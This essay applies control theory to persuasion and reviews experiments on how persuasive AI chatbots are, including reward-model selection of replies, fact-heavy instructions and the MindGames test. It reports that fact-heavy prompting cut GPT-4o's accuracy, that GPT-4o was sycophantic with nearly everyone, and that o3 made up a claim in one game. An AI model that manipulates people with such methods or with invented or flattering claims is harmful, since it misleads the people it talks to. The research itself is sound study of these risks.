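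Kennaway's claim appears to contradict a well-known theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), which has over 1,700 citations according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Conant and Ashby set out to show that anyone who wants to regulate a system well must make a model of it, but they proved a much weaker result than the title states.

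The theorem concerns a system in some state, a regulator that chooses an action, and an outcome that depends on both. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, or how spread out they are. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. Suppose a listener is cheerful half the time and irritable the other half, and the persuader can either joke or apologize. Joking works only when the listener is cheerful, and apologizing works only when the listener is irritable. A persuader who chooses by tossing a coin succeeds half the time, which gives the highest possible entropy for two outcomes.

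The proof first shows that an optimal regulator produces a single outcome in each state. If a regulator sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, shifting its choices toward whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator would not be optimal. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but this achieves nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator always picks the same action in the same state. Its action is then a function of the state, so anyone who knew the state could look up the action in a table. In the example, the table has two rows: joke if cheerful, apologize if irritable.

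In the theorem, "being a model" means only having such a table, which has some odd consequences. If a single remark worked in both moods, a persuader who always made it would be an optimal regulator and would count as a model of the listener, despite paying no attention to the listener. A persuader who joked with the irritable listener and apologized to the cheerful one would fail every time. Because the outcome would never vary, its entropy would be zero, so this persuader would also be optimal. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though they describe these as unnecessarily complex.

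They also call regulation by error, the kind a thermostat performs, "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because the error has to occur before the regulator can respond to it. Their example of something better is a cow in a stream of icy air, whose nervous system senses the cold at the skin and generates heat before the blood has cooled. Similarly, a salesperson might learn that the customer's spouse opposes the purchase and deal with the objection before the customer raises it. This is a good reason to want information about causes, but a theorem about the best possible regulator doesn't show that an adequate one needs the same information.

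John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. One objection is that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. For a persuader, working out whether the listener is irritable may be the hardest part. Another objection is that a regulator which only copied its input to its output would count as a model of a system of any complexity.

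Wentworth then asks when a regulator really would have to build a model. In his version, information arrives in two stages. The regulator first receives some data about the system and stores a summary of it. Later it receives a second piece of information, which determines what task it faces, and only then does it act. He proves that the summary must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities that the data justify assigning to the system's possible states, provided that three conditions hold:

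- the regulator acts optimally;
- it stores as little as it can;
- the possible tasks are varied enough that any difference in those probabilities would change the best action in at least one of them.

A thermostat doesn't meet these conditions, since it has one task and can take a fresh reading whenever it needs one. A salesperson with one product and one customer is in much the same position. A confidence trickster who spends a month getting to know someone before knowing whether to ask for a loan, a signature or an introduction is closer to Wentworth's case and has to remember far more. The need for a model seems to grow with the number of things the persuader may want from the same person. The proof covers only a perfect regulator with no wasted memory, so it suggests that real persuaders tend to need a model but doesn't show that they must have one.

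Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, defend the slogan by changing what it means to have a model. They count an agent as a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environmental states paired with it in that set and treat the list as the agent's "belief". If a thermostat keeps a room between 64 and 66 degrees, for instance, an observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs defined this way always update consistently as new readings arrive, so every good regulator has a model in this sense.

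The model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore one belief that never changes. They stress that the belief belongs to the observer as much as to the device, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. By their definition, Kennaway's critics are right that a thermostat has a model, but we can't infer from this how much a persuader has to know.

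### A model of the disturbance

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976, sets two conditions a controller must meet to remove the error completely and keep doing so when the controlled system's properties change slightly. The controller must use feedback of the quantity it controls, and it must contain a copy of the process that generates the signals it has to track or cancel. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, describe the copy as both necessary and sufficient in the linear case.

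The copy represents the outside influence, not the plant. In the earlier example, a running total of errors cancelled the listener's steady drift of 3 points a turn. Such a drift comes from a process in which the next value equals the last one. The running total behaves the same way, because it stays constant once the error reaches zero. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives this integral term as the familiar example of an internal model.

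A different disturbance needs a different copy. Suppose the listener slides back by 3 points on one turn and moves forward by 3 on the next, perhaps because they alternate between talking to an opponent and a supporter. With a gain of 0.5 and a push equal to the error, agreement ends up swinging 2 points either side of the target. Adding a fifth of the running total makes the swings slightly larger. To remove them completely, the controller needs a part that keeps alternating when the error is zero.

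Kennaway maintained that a PID controller contains no model, even though the engineer who tunes it has one. For the integral term, this seems wrong even by his own definition, because the running total corresponds to the drift and stays constant when the drift does. But this model is very small, containing only the assumption that the disturbance won't change. The proportional controllers in his robot lack even that assumption.

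A persuader rarely needs the perfect regulation that the principle concerns, since few would care whether agreement ended at 58 or at 60. Wonham notes that feedback alone can reduce the error, though making it small takes a high loop gain. His 2018 version extends beyond linear systems, but it still assumes perfect regulation and a system that settles into the same pattern of tracking from any starting point. He also says the principle represents only a primitive kind of intelligence. For persuasion, its most useful lesson is that knowing the pattern of opposing influences can help more than knowing the listener. For example, someone who knows that a customer talks to a sceptical brother every Sunday can plan to call on Mondays.

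### Steering what nobody can predict

Chaotic systems are a harder test of whether control needs prediction. In such a system small differences grow exponentially, so that long-range forecasts fail even when the rule that drives the system is known exactly. A standard example is a number x between 0 and 1 that changes at each step according to

next x = 4x(1 − x)

An error in x doubles at each step on average, so a forecast based on a measurement accurate to one part in a billion would be useless after about 30 steps. A measurement a thousand times more precise would add only about ten steps.

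Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in 2023 that chaos limits what even a superintelligence could predict. More computing power doesn't remove the limit, because it comes from imprecise measurements. If human brains or societies are chaotic in the relevant way, no AI could compute months in advance what a particular person will think.

Control can be easier than prediction. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny corrections can hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern. Such a system keeps passing near states, or repeating cycles of states, that it would stay in if it reached them exactly. The controller waits until the system comes close to the target state or cycle, then applies a small correction at every step. To calculate the corrections, it needs a model of how the system behaves near the target, which an experimenter can estimate from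 past observations without knowing the system's equations.

In the example, x would stay at 0.75 if it got there, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 is 0.75. Near that value, each step reverses the deviation and roughly doubles it, so the local model is a single number, −2. Without control, x goes from 0.757 to 0.736, 0.778, 0.692 and 0.853. A controller that adds twice the current deviation to the next value takes x from 0.757 to 0.7498 and then to 0.75, where it stays. If the controller acts only when x is within 0.01 of the target, it has to wait over a hundred steps on average, but it never needs a correction larger than 0.02. The local model can also be quite inaccurate, since a controller using any estimate between −1 and −3 would still shrink small deviations.

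Kestutis Pyragas found in 1992 that a controller can work with less information. His method compares the system's output with its output one cycle earlier and pushes the system in proportion to the difference. In the example, where a cycle is one step, adding 0.7 times the latest change in x to the next value makes x settle at 0.75 once it is close, though more slowly. The controller doesn't use the number −2 or the target, but someone still has to know the length of the cycle and choose the multiplier, which here must be between 0.5 and 1.

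Heninger's limit therefore doesn't rule out manipulation. A person could be unpredictable over six months and still be steerable from one week to the next. But these methods only partly support the claim that a persuader needs no individual forecast, because Pyragas's controller is the only one that works without one. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's local model is an individual forecast of the next step.

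Either method would also be difficult to apply to a person. Both select among states that the system already passes near by itself, so a persuader could use them to keep someone in a passing mood but not to lead that person to an entirely new belief. The readings must be very accurate. In the example, an error of 0.01 leaves x about 0.02 from the target, outside the range in which the controller acts. To estimate a local model, an experimenter watches the system return repeatedly to nearly the same state, but a listener who has heard an argument is no longer in the same state when the persuader repeats it.

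### Choosing what to say

The biggest difficulty for persuasion is the enormous number of possible remarks. If the error shows only that the listener isn't convinced yet, the controller can't tell from it which remark to try next.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a persuader has 100 arguments, that 5 of them would convince this listener, and that the persuader has no idea which. Failed arguments do no harm, and the persuader tries them in random order without repeating any. The 5 that work divide the other 95 into six groups, which are equally long on average, so about 16 failures come before the first success. The persuader therefore needs about 17 attempts on average. If the conversation lasts only seven turns, the chance that every attempt fails is

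95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 × 92/97 × 91/96 × 90/95 × 89/94 ≈ 0.69

which leaves a 31 percent chance of success. Having more arguments to choose from makes little difference. If 5 percent of an unlimited supply would work, the chance is 30 percent.

Feedback contributes almost nothing to this result. A persuader who read the same seven arguments from a card and ignored every reply would also have a 31 percent chance of success. Listening only allows the persuader to stop after succeeding. A "no" carries little information because it was always the likely answer. The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides one bit of information, so seven such answers could pick out one possibility from 128. The first reply here provides about 0.29 bits.

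Knowing how people in general respond shortens the search considerably. Suppose that experience with other people lets the persuader shortlist 20 arguments, including 4 of the 5 that would work. Trying seven from the shortlist succeeds 85 percent of the time. The persuader has not forecast how this listener will respond to any given argument, and still uses the replies only to decide when to stop.

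Replies become valuable when they carry information about untried arguments. Suppose the 100 arguments fall into ten topics of ten, such as cost, safety and fairness, and the 5 that would work are all in the one topic this listener cares about. A persuader who knows the topics but ignores the replies does best by trying one argument from each of seven topics, which succeeds 35 percent of the time. If each reply also reveals whether the topic was right, the persuader can leave wrong topics and stay with the right one, which raises the chance to 62 percent. The persuader can do better still by using the first turn to ask what the listener is worried about. If the answer is honest, trying six arguments from that topic is certain to succeed, because only five of its ten arguments fail.

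| What the persuader knows | Use of replies | Success within 7 turns |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about which arguments work | to stop after a success | 31% |
| a shortlist of 20 that includes 4 of the 5 | to stop after a success | 85% |
| how the arguments divide into topics | none | 35% |
| how the arguments divide into topics | to tell whether the topic was right | 62% |
| how the arguments divide into topics | to learn the topic by asking first | 100% |

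The last three persuaders have the same arguments and knowledge, so the differences between them come only from how they use the replies. In this example, feedback can nearly triple the chance of success, but only for someone who already knows which arguments belong together. If the listener says "I'm worried about the cost", the persuader has to recognize that a remark about monthly payments is relevant and one about safety ratings isn't.

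The example makes the persuader's task easier than it would be in reality. A failed argument can hurt the persuader's chances, people don't always give their true reasons, and some listeners wouldn't be persuaded by any argument. The example also leaves out that a good conversationalist can rephrase a partly successful argument or combine it with another. These complications would change the percentages, but a persuader with no knowledge of people still wouldn't know what to say next.

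A persuader can therefore do without a long-range forecast of the listener, equations for how the listener thinks, or an explanation of why the listener's views are drifting. In favorable cases, the persuader doesn't even need to know how large an effect each remark has. It is much harder to do without knowing which way a kind of remark usually moves people and which remarks address which concerns. That knowledge doesn't have to be an explicit theory. A salesperson may have picked up the habit of mentioning the guarantee whenever a customer hesitates over the price, without ever asking why it works. The habit plays the same role as the wiring of Kennaway's thermostat, except that the salesperson learned it from experience with earlier customers.

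## Does answering a person's replies persuade better than a fixed message?

In the invented example with 100 arguments, a persuader who used the listener's replies succeeded nearly three times as often as one who ignored them. Experiments can test whether using replies helps that much with real people by comparing a live conversation, which can run in closed loop, with a static message, a persuasive text that is open-loop because it stays the same whatever the reader thinks of it. Chatbots have made this comparison much cheaper because researchers no longer have to train and pay a human persuader for every conversation.

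### Live conversation against a static message

The largest of these comparisons is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three online experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues and 19 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting by text with a model instructed to persuade them. They could leave after two turns and had to finish by the tenth. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and other participants only read a 200-word persuasive message written by one of the models.

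Conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41 percent) further than its static message did. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52 percent). Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the same figures imply that each static message moved people by about 7 points, so the models could achieve roughly two-thirds of their effect without seeing any replies.

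Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from conversation. They ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on politics in school classrooms. GPT-4 argued against whatever view the participant already held, in one of four ways:

- a single general message;
- a single message that suited the participant's age, religion, politics and other background;
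- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that uses questions to help people find their own reasons to change.

Argyle and colleagues expected persuasion to increase in that order. Instead, the two messages and the direct conversation had similar effects, mostly between 2.5 and 4 points. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on attitudes about immigration.

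The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 to 2 points. If a static message has an effect of 3 points, a gain of 41 to 52 percent adds only 1.2 to 1.6 points, which their experiments could easily have missed. Their conversations were also shorter, lasting a few minutes at most. When they had an AI summarize each participant's messages in one sentence, the core arguments were much the same in every condition. But the static messages sometimes did better than the conversations, so the data give no positive evidence of a gain that the experiments were too small to detect.

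*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) compared conversation with fixed text, using both human and AI persuaders. The study asked 200 people five yes-or-no policy questions in Hebrew, such as whether to tax fatty foods. Fifty participants discussed the questions with another person on the messaging app Telegram, and 50 discussed them with a GPT-4 chatbot. The rest read one paragraph on each question, written either by a person or by the AI. Participants changed 23.6 percent of their answers after talking to a person and 21.2 percent after reading a person's paragraphs. With the AI, the figures were 19.2 percent for conversation and 18.4 percent for reading. None of the differences was significant.

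This is a weak test of feedback. Havin and Kleinman counted every changed answer, including changes away from the partner's opinion, and had no group that received nothing, so some of the changes may reflect people answering inconsistently. The sample was also small. If we treat all 250 answers in each condition as independent, which is generous, the margin of error on the difference between the AI conditions is about 7 points. A 41 percent relative gain over the AI's paragraphs would be 7.5 points, so they had at best about a 50 percent chance of detecting it.

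Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, tried harder to keep the content the same. They chose five arguments for recycling and five for using public transit, each with a supporting fact. Participants received one set of five as an essay, in a conversation with a chatbot, or in a text-based story game. In the conversation and the game, a program checked after every turn which facts had not yet come up and steered later turns toward them.

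Among chatbot users, 79 percent said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29 percent of essay readers and 14 percent of game players. But only 29 percent of chatbot users reported a stronger intention to act, the same share as among essay readers. The study had just 43 participants across the three formats, so these percentages could easily be far off. They also rely on people's own judgments of how much they had changed, which can be wrong. Game players reported learning less than essay readers did, yet scored higher on a quiz the next day.

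The game also responded to what people typed, so its poor result suggests that interaction alone doesn't persuade. Even the chatbot's feedback loop differed from a persuader's, because its program measured how many facts remained rather than how far the participant was from agreeing.

| Comparison | Measure | Static | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | points of agreement gained | about 7.2 | about 10.1 |
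| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | points of agreement gained | about 6.9 | about 10.5 |
| Argyle and colleagues, direct argument | points of agreement gained | about 2.5 to 4 | similar |
| Havin and Kleinman, AI partner | answers changed | 18.4% | 19.2% |
| Havin and Kleinman, human partner | answers changed | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Alavi and colleagues, essay and chatbot | people who said the topic had become more important | 29% | 79% |
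| Alavi and colleagues, essay and chatbot | people who reported a stronger intention to act | 29% | 29% |

The first two rows deserve the most weight because their experiments were the largest. Their results make it likely that conversation can persuade better than a short static message, but they don't show that feedback is the reason.

### Knowing, predicting and listening to the person

If feedback works by fitting the argument to the person, information about the person should help too. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model each participant's starting score and written reasons for it in one experiment. In others, they trained models on such data together with facts such as age, education and party. On average, personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

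A persuader can therefore do nearly as well without a file on the person, which supports the weakest claim about persuasion, that it doesn't require an individual forecast. It is less clear what the result shows about feedback. The models may have gained little from the file because they could learn the same things from the replies, but the tailored message in Argyle and colleagues' experiments also did not detectably outperform the general one, and there the persuader had no replies to learn from. A simpler explanation is that much the same arguments work on most people. If so, real audiences differ from the invented listeners, each of whom cared about only one topic in ten.

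Predicting the person's response at each turn helped more. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, which predicted from the conversation so far how much a proposed reply would change the participant's belief. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.32 points for two Meta models that anyone can download and modify. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

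The same method added only 0.63 points on average for models from leading developers. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may write replies so similar that choosing among them with a reward model makes little difference.

The reward model works in closed loop, since its choice can depend on what the participant has just said. It also makes something close to an individual forecast, although it learned to from other people's conversations. But we can't tell how much either contributed to the gain. A high-scoring reply might suit this participant in particular, or it might work on almost anybody. The chosen replies contained more factual claims, about 1.15 extra per conversation with the open models, which points at least partly to the second explanation. Researchers could settle the question by hiding the participant's replies from the reward model and measuring how much of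 the 2.32-point gain remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the persuading models different instructions about strategy. The instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, where the model draws out and listens to the person's views before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction, as did moral reframing, where the model fits the case to the listener's values.

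The feedback view doesn't easily explain this, because deep canvassing collects readings before acting, like the persuader in the invented example who first asked what the listener was worried about. Argyle and colleagues' motivational interview relied even more on the participant's replies, since GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments, and it also did poorly. One possible reason is that questions take up turns that could have been used for arguments. In a seven-turn conversation, losing those turns may reduce persuasion more than knowing the person better increases it.

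Responding to someone can also mean adjusting the tone. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied this in an experiment with 616 people, most of whom spoke aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. They looked for sycophancy, such as praising the person's insight or softening every disagreement. Sycophancy was not associated with how far people's opinions moved, though it did affect how they experienced the conversation. But GPT-4o was sycophantic with almost everyone, so there were few conversations without sycophancy for comparison.

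### AI against expert persuaders

Human persuaders can also answer replies, and some have years of practice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them to leading AI models across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the four experiments measured agreement with UK policy positions on the same 0 to 100 scale, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. They instructed the AI models to use the fact-heavy strategy.

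The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. In every group except the general public, the top persuader won £1,000.

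| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with a chat on a neutral topic | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also check what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by about 1 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

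Both sides in this contest could answer replies, so having feedback can't explain why the AI won. It might have made better use of the replies, but its messages were also longer and faster. They averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed in another condition, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (margin of error about ±1.7).

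The researchers also used feedback to enforce the length limit. Some models regularly wrote more words than they were told to, and others wrote fewer. Each day, the researchers compared a model's running average with the target and changed its instructions to make up the accumulated difference. For example, if they wanted an average of 50 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations, they would ask for 40 in the second half. The limited AI averaged 55 words, close to the debaters' 54. This worked without predicting how any model would respond, because asking a model for fewer words generally makes its messages shorter.

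The tie suggests that the AI was not much better than the experts at using replies. If it had been, it should have kept some of its lead when it wrote short messages. It even had more replies to work with, because its limited conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7. But we can learn little from the result about how much feedback helps, since the limited AI still answered every reply. It was also both slower and briefer, so we can't be sure which change caused its 4.2-point loss.

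The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence shows that its advantage extends beyond answers on a rating scale, at least when the stakes are small. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The experiment didn't test an AI whose replies were limited in length and speed, so we don't know whether the same explanation applies to donations.

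### How much can the amount of information explain?

Both Hackenburg papers attribute much of AI's persuasiveness to the number of facts it supplies. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims a fact-checker could verify. Strategies that produced more claims generally persuaded more, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions tested.

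The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation when it could write at length and about 12 when its length was limited. With the limit, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

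Claims don't have to be true to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, the fact-heavy instructions made a March 2025 version of GPT-4o more persuasive but lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. In 2026, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Selecting replies by their effect on belief, as the reward model does, therefore does little to favor accurate claims.

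Extra information may also explain the advantage of conversation over a static message, but rough calculations leave this uncertain. If every claim adds 0.30 points, a conversation would need 10 to 12 more claims than the message to explain the whole difference, yet the average conversation in the 2025 experiments contained only 5.6. The effect may instead depend on the proportional increase in claims, as the 2026 analysis assumes. In that case, tripling the number from 12 to 37 added about 4.2 points, or about 2.6 per doubling. A conversation would then need only two to three times as many claims as the message, which seven turns could easily supply. This second estimate assumes that making fewer claims caused the limited AI's entire loss.

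The number of claims alone can't explain how persuasive the coached debaters were. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a total of about 4.6, yet they persuaded as well as the limited AI did with 12. Better choice of claims, long preparation, or more skilful answers to what the listener said may have helped them. Answering the listener more skilfully would be feedback, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the others.

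In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four models the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in 2025. Overall, the instructions made no clear difference in an experiment with 12,988 people. They slightly increased the estimated effects of Claude, Gemini and Grok, but reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, measured by the share of people who took the chatbot's side. Newer models may already use plenty of facts without being told to. The result is therefore clearer evidence against the instructions as a reliable technique than against information as the cause of persuasion.

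### A test that would isolate feedback

Live conversation differs from a static message in several ways besides feedback. It usually contains more words and facts, and it takes longer. Participants have to read closely enough to reply, and they may feel that somebody is listening to them.

These differences are even larger in Chen and colleagues' comparison of chatbots with a political campaign video. On immigration, the chatbots increased support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, several times as many as a speaker says in a minute. A campaign could use this comparison to choose how to reach voters, but we can learn little from it about why conversation works.

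To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers could give one person the messages that an AI wrote for somebody else. Suppose Alice talks with the AI about raising the minimum wage. Ben then starts a conversation on the same subject and receives the messages the AI sent Alice, in the same order and with the same delays, whatever he writes. Both spend a similar amount of time and have to type replies, but only Alice's replies affect what the AI says. If researchers assigned many people at random to Alice's role or Ben's, the difference in their average change of opinion would measure the effect of answering a person's own replies.

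However, Ben may notice that the messages don't answer his replies. If he writes about his small business and the next message sympathizes with his job in a hospital, he may decide the AI is broken and stop taking it seriously. Alice's views would then change more than Ben's even if the choice of arguments made no difference. Researchers could reduce this problem by pairing people who start with similar views and reasons. They could also add a third condition, in which the AI begins each message by acknowledging what the participant wrote but then gives Alice's arguments unchanged. If people in this condition changed their views as much as Alice's group, the benefit of conversation would come from the AI seeming to listen. If they changed their views less, choosing arguments in response to the replies would probably be contributing to the persuasion.

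The test could also make feedback look more useful than it is, because an open-loop persuader wouldn't normally use a script meant for somebody else. In the invented example, messages chosen to suit one listener's topic would persuade a different listener at most 10 percent of the time, because only one listener in ten cares about the same topic. A persuader who ignored replies but tried a new topic each turn would succeed 35 percent of the time. A fair experiment would therefore also include the fixed series of messages that works best on people in general, with the same length as the live conversation. If that series persuaded people as often as the live conversation did, knowledge of people in general could explain the persuasion, and feedback would be adding little.

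None of these experiments ran such a test. Neither did *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), although its design was similar. It tried to encourage environmentally friendly behavior in about 1,200 American adults, using a static statement, a personalized chatbot, or a "non-personal" chatbot that did not adapt to individual users. But the non-personal chatbot was still interactive, so it may have responded to what people wrote. Participants' responses also barely changed overall, so there was little persuasion for feedback to explain.

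Doudkin and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants, some based on the real people's data and others invented. These simulated participants changed their views significantly. They may be much easier to persuade than real people, so the matched-script test will need real participants.

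## Can a persuader succeed without working out what the person believes and wants?

If most of a chatbot's persuasive effect comes from the number of facts it supplies, it may hardly need to understand the person it is talking to. The experiments on live conversation couldn't settle this, because an argument that persuades most people does so whether or not the persuader understands them. A better test is a task in which saying everything fails and the right thing to say depends on the person.

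Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent believes and wants, and to use that knowledge. Psychologists often test it with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and someone moves it to a box without her seeing. A child then has to predict where Sally will look for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that a child could pass by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without considering Sally's beliefs. To test whether people and language models can also plan how to change what someone believes, they used a persuasion game called MindGames.

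### A game in which saying everything fails

The persuader and the target discuss three proposals, A, B and C, by text. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, which makes nine facts. In the game about AI policy, the three things are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine facts and wants the target to choose A. The target knows only five, and chooses the proposal with the best total score according to its own likes and dislikes.

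In every game, the target starts out preferring a rival to proposal A. It would switch to A after learning two particular facts, but after learning all the facts it would choose the other rival.

In Moore and colleagues' example, the target starts out preferring C, and the persuader wants them to choose A. The persuader says that A will speed up development, which the target likes, so A gains a point. The persuader then says that C will reduce safety and control, so C loses a point, and the target switches to A. If the persuader then adds, truthfully, that B will increase both speed and trust, B gains two points because the target likes both. The target chooses B, and the persuader loses the game.

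A persuader who revealed facts at random would rarely win. Two of the nine facts are needed, two spoil the result, and five make no difference. If the persuader picks n facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both spoilers, and the bracketed factor is the chance that both needed facts then come up. Their product is highest, at 7.5 percent, when n is 6.

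Each game has a revealed version, in which the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and a hidden version, in which the persuader has to ask about this or infer it.

### Against a rational bot

The target in the first experiment was a program that Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. It accepts every fact it receives and truthfully answers questions about its information and preferences. It provides information only when asked, and charm and pressure have no effect on it.

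OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, won 65 percent of revealed games but 6 percent of hidden ones, no better than random disclosure. The 124 human persuaders won 22 percent of revealed games and 29 percent of hidden ones. The human results came from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*. In that study, people also beat an earlier OpenAI model, o1, at the main task but lost to it when the task required little inference about the target.

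People seem to have won hidden games by asking first. They asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and disclosed 2.5 facts, close to the two needed to win. o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. In one published dialogue, o3 opened by announcing four facts, including that its own proposal would increase both speed and trust. It didn't ask how the target, a bot, felt about speed and trust until its fourth message, and the bot replied that it disliked both. o3 then claimed that the effect on safety was about three times as large as the others. The bot ignored this claim, which o3 had made up, since the facts in the game specify only whether something rises or falls.

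This case is hard for feedback control because a persuader who discloses a fact that undermines their case can't withdraw it, and may not be able to correct the error later. The persuader therefore has to learn about the person before acting. Asking first also worked best in the invented example with 100 arguments, but there a wrong argument did no harm.

o3's success in revealed games shows that it could often work out which facts to disclose once it knew the target's mind. Its weakness was in finding out. Moore and colleagues suggest that people understand beliefs and desires as causes of behavior, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and remarks that tend to work. They acknowledge that the scores could have other causes. o3 may be poor at planning over several turns or at keeping track of what the target has heard, and it may have been at a disadvantage with a partner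 that offers so little help.

The bot also relied on GPT-4o to recognize questions and disclosures. In a check of 74 messages from all three experiments, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed something. Such mistakes presumably affected revealed games too, so they are unlikely to explain why o3 did so much worse in hidden games.

### Against people

In the second experiment, the targets were people instead of a bot. Moore and colleagues told each target what to like and dislike and paid a bonus for choosing well by those values. In hidden games, o3 won 51 percent and human persuaders won 34 percent. In revealed games, o3 won 66 percent and human persuaders won 35 percent.

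These figures come from 184 of the 413 games, including 43 hidden games with o3 and 44 with human persuaders. Of the rest, 47 were never finished, and Moore and colleagues discarded 182 because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values. Targets made that choice before the persuader had written anything, so the filter shouldn't favor either kind of persuader, but it may have selected unusually careful targets. With so few games, o3's lead in hidden games could be due to chance, though its lead in revealed games probably isn't.

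The third experiment let targets follow their own values. A survey first asked them how much they wanted each thing to rise or fall, for example whether they wanted faster development of language models. Persuaders could win by changing what targets cared about as well as what they knew. Human persuaders won 37 percent of hidden games and 54 percent of revealed ones, while o3 won 43 percent and 94 percent.

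The exclusions were even heavier here, leaving 146 of 422 games, only 41 of them with o3. The 94 percent figure comes from 17 wins in 18 games. Taken at face value, it suggests that knowing the person helps a great deal, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small effect of personalization in far larger experiments. But when Moore and colleagues restored the games they had excluded for a mismatched first choice, the difference between o3's hidden and revealed games was no longer significant, and o3's lead over people in hidden games became significant. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that o3 persuades people better than other people do, but weak evidence about how much it gains from knowing what they believe and want.

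The last two columns of the table give averages per hidden game.

| Target | Persuader | Won, hidden | Won, revealed | Questions asked | Facts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Rational bot | people | 29% | 22% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People with assigned values | people | 34% | 35% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
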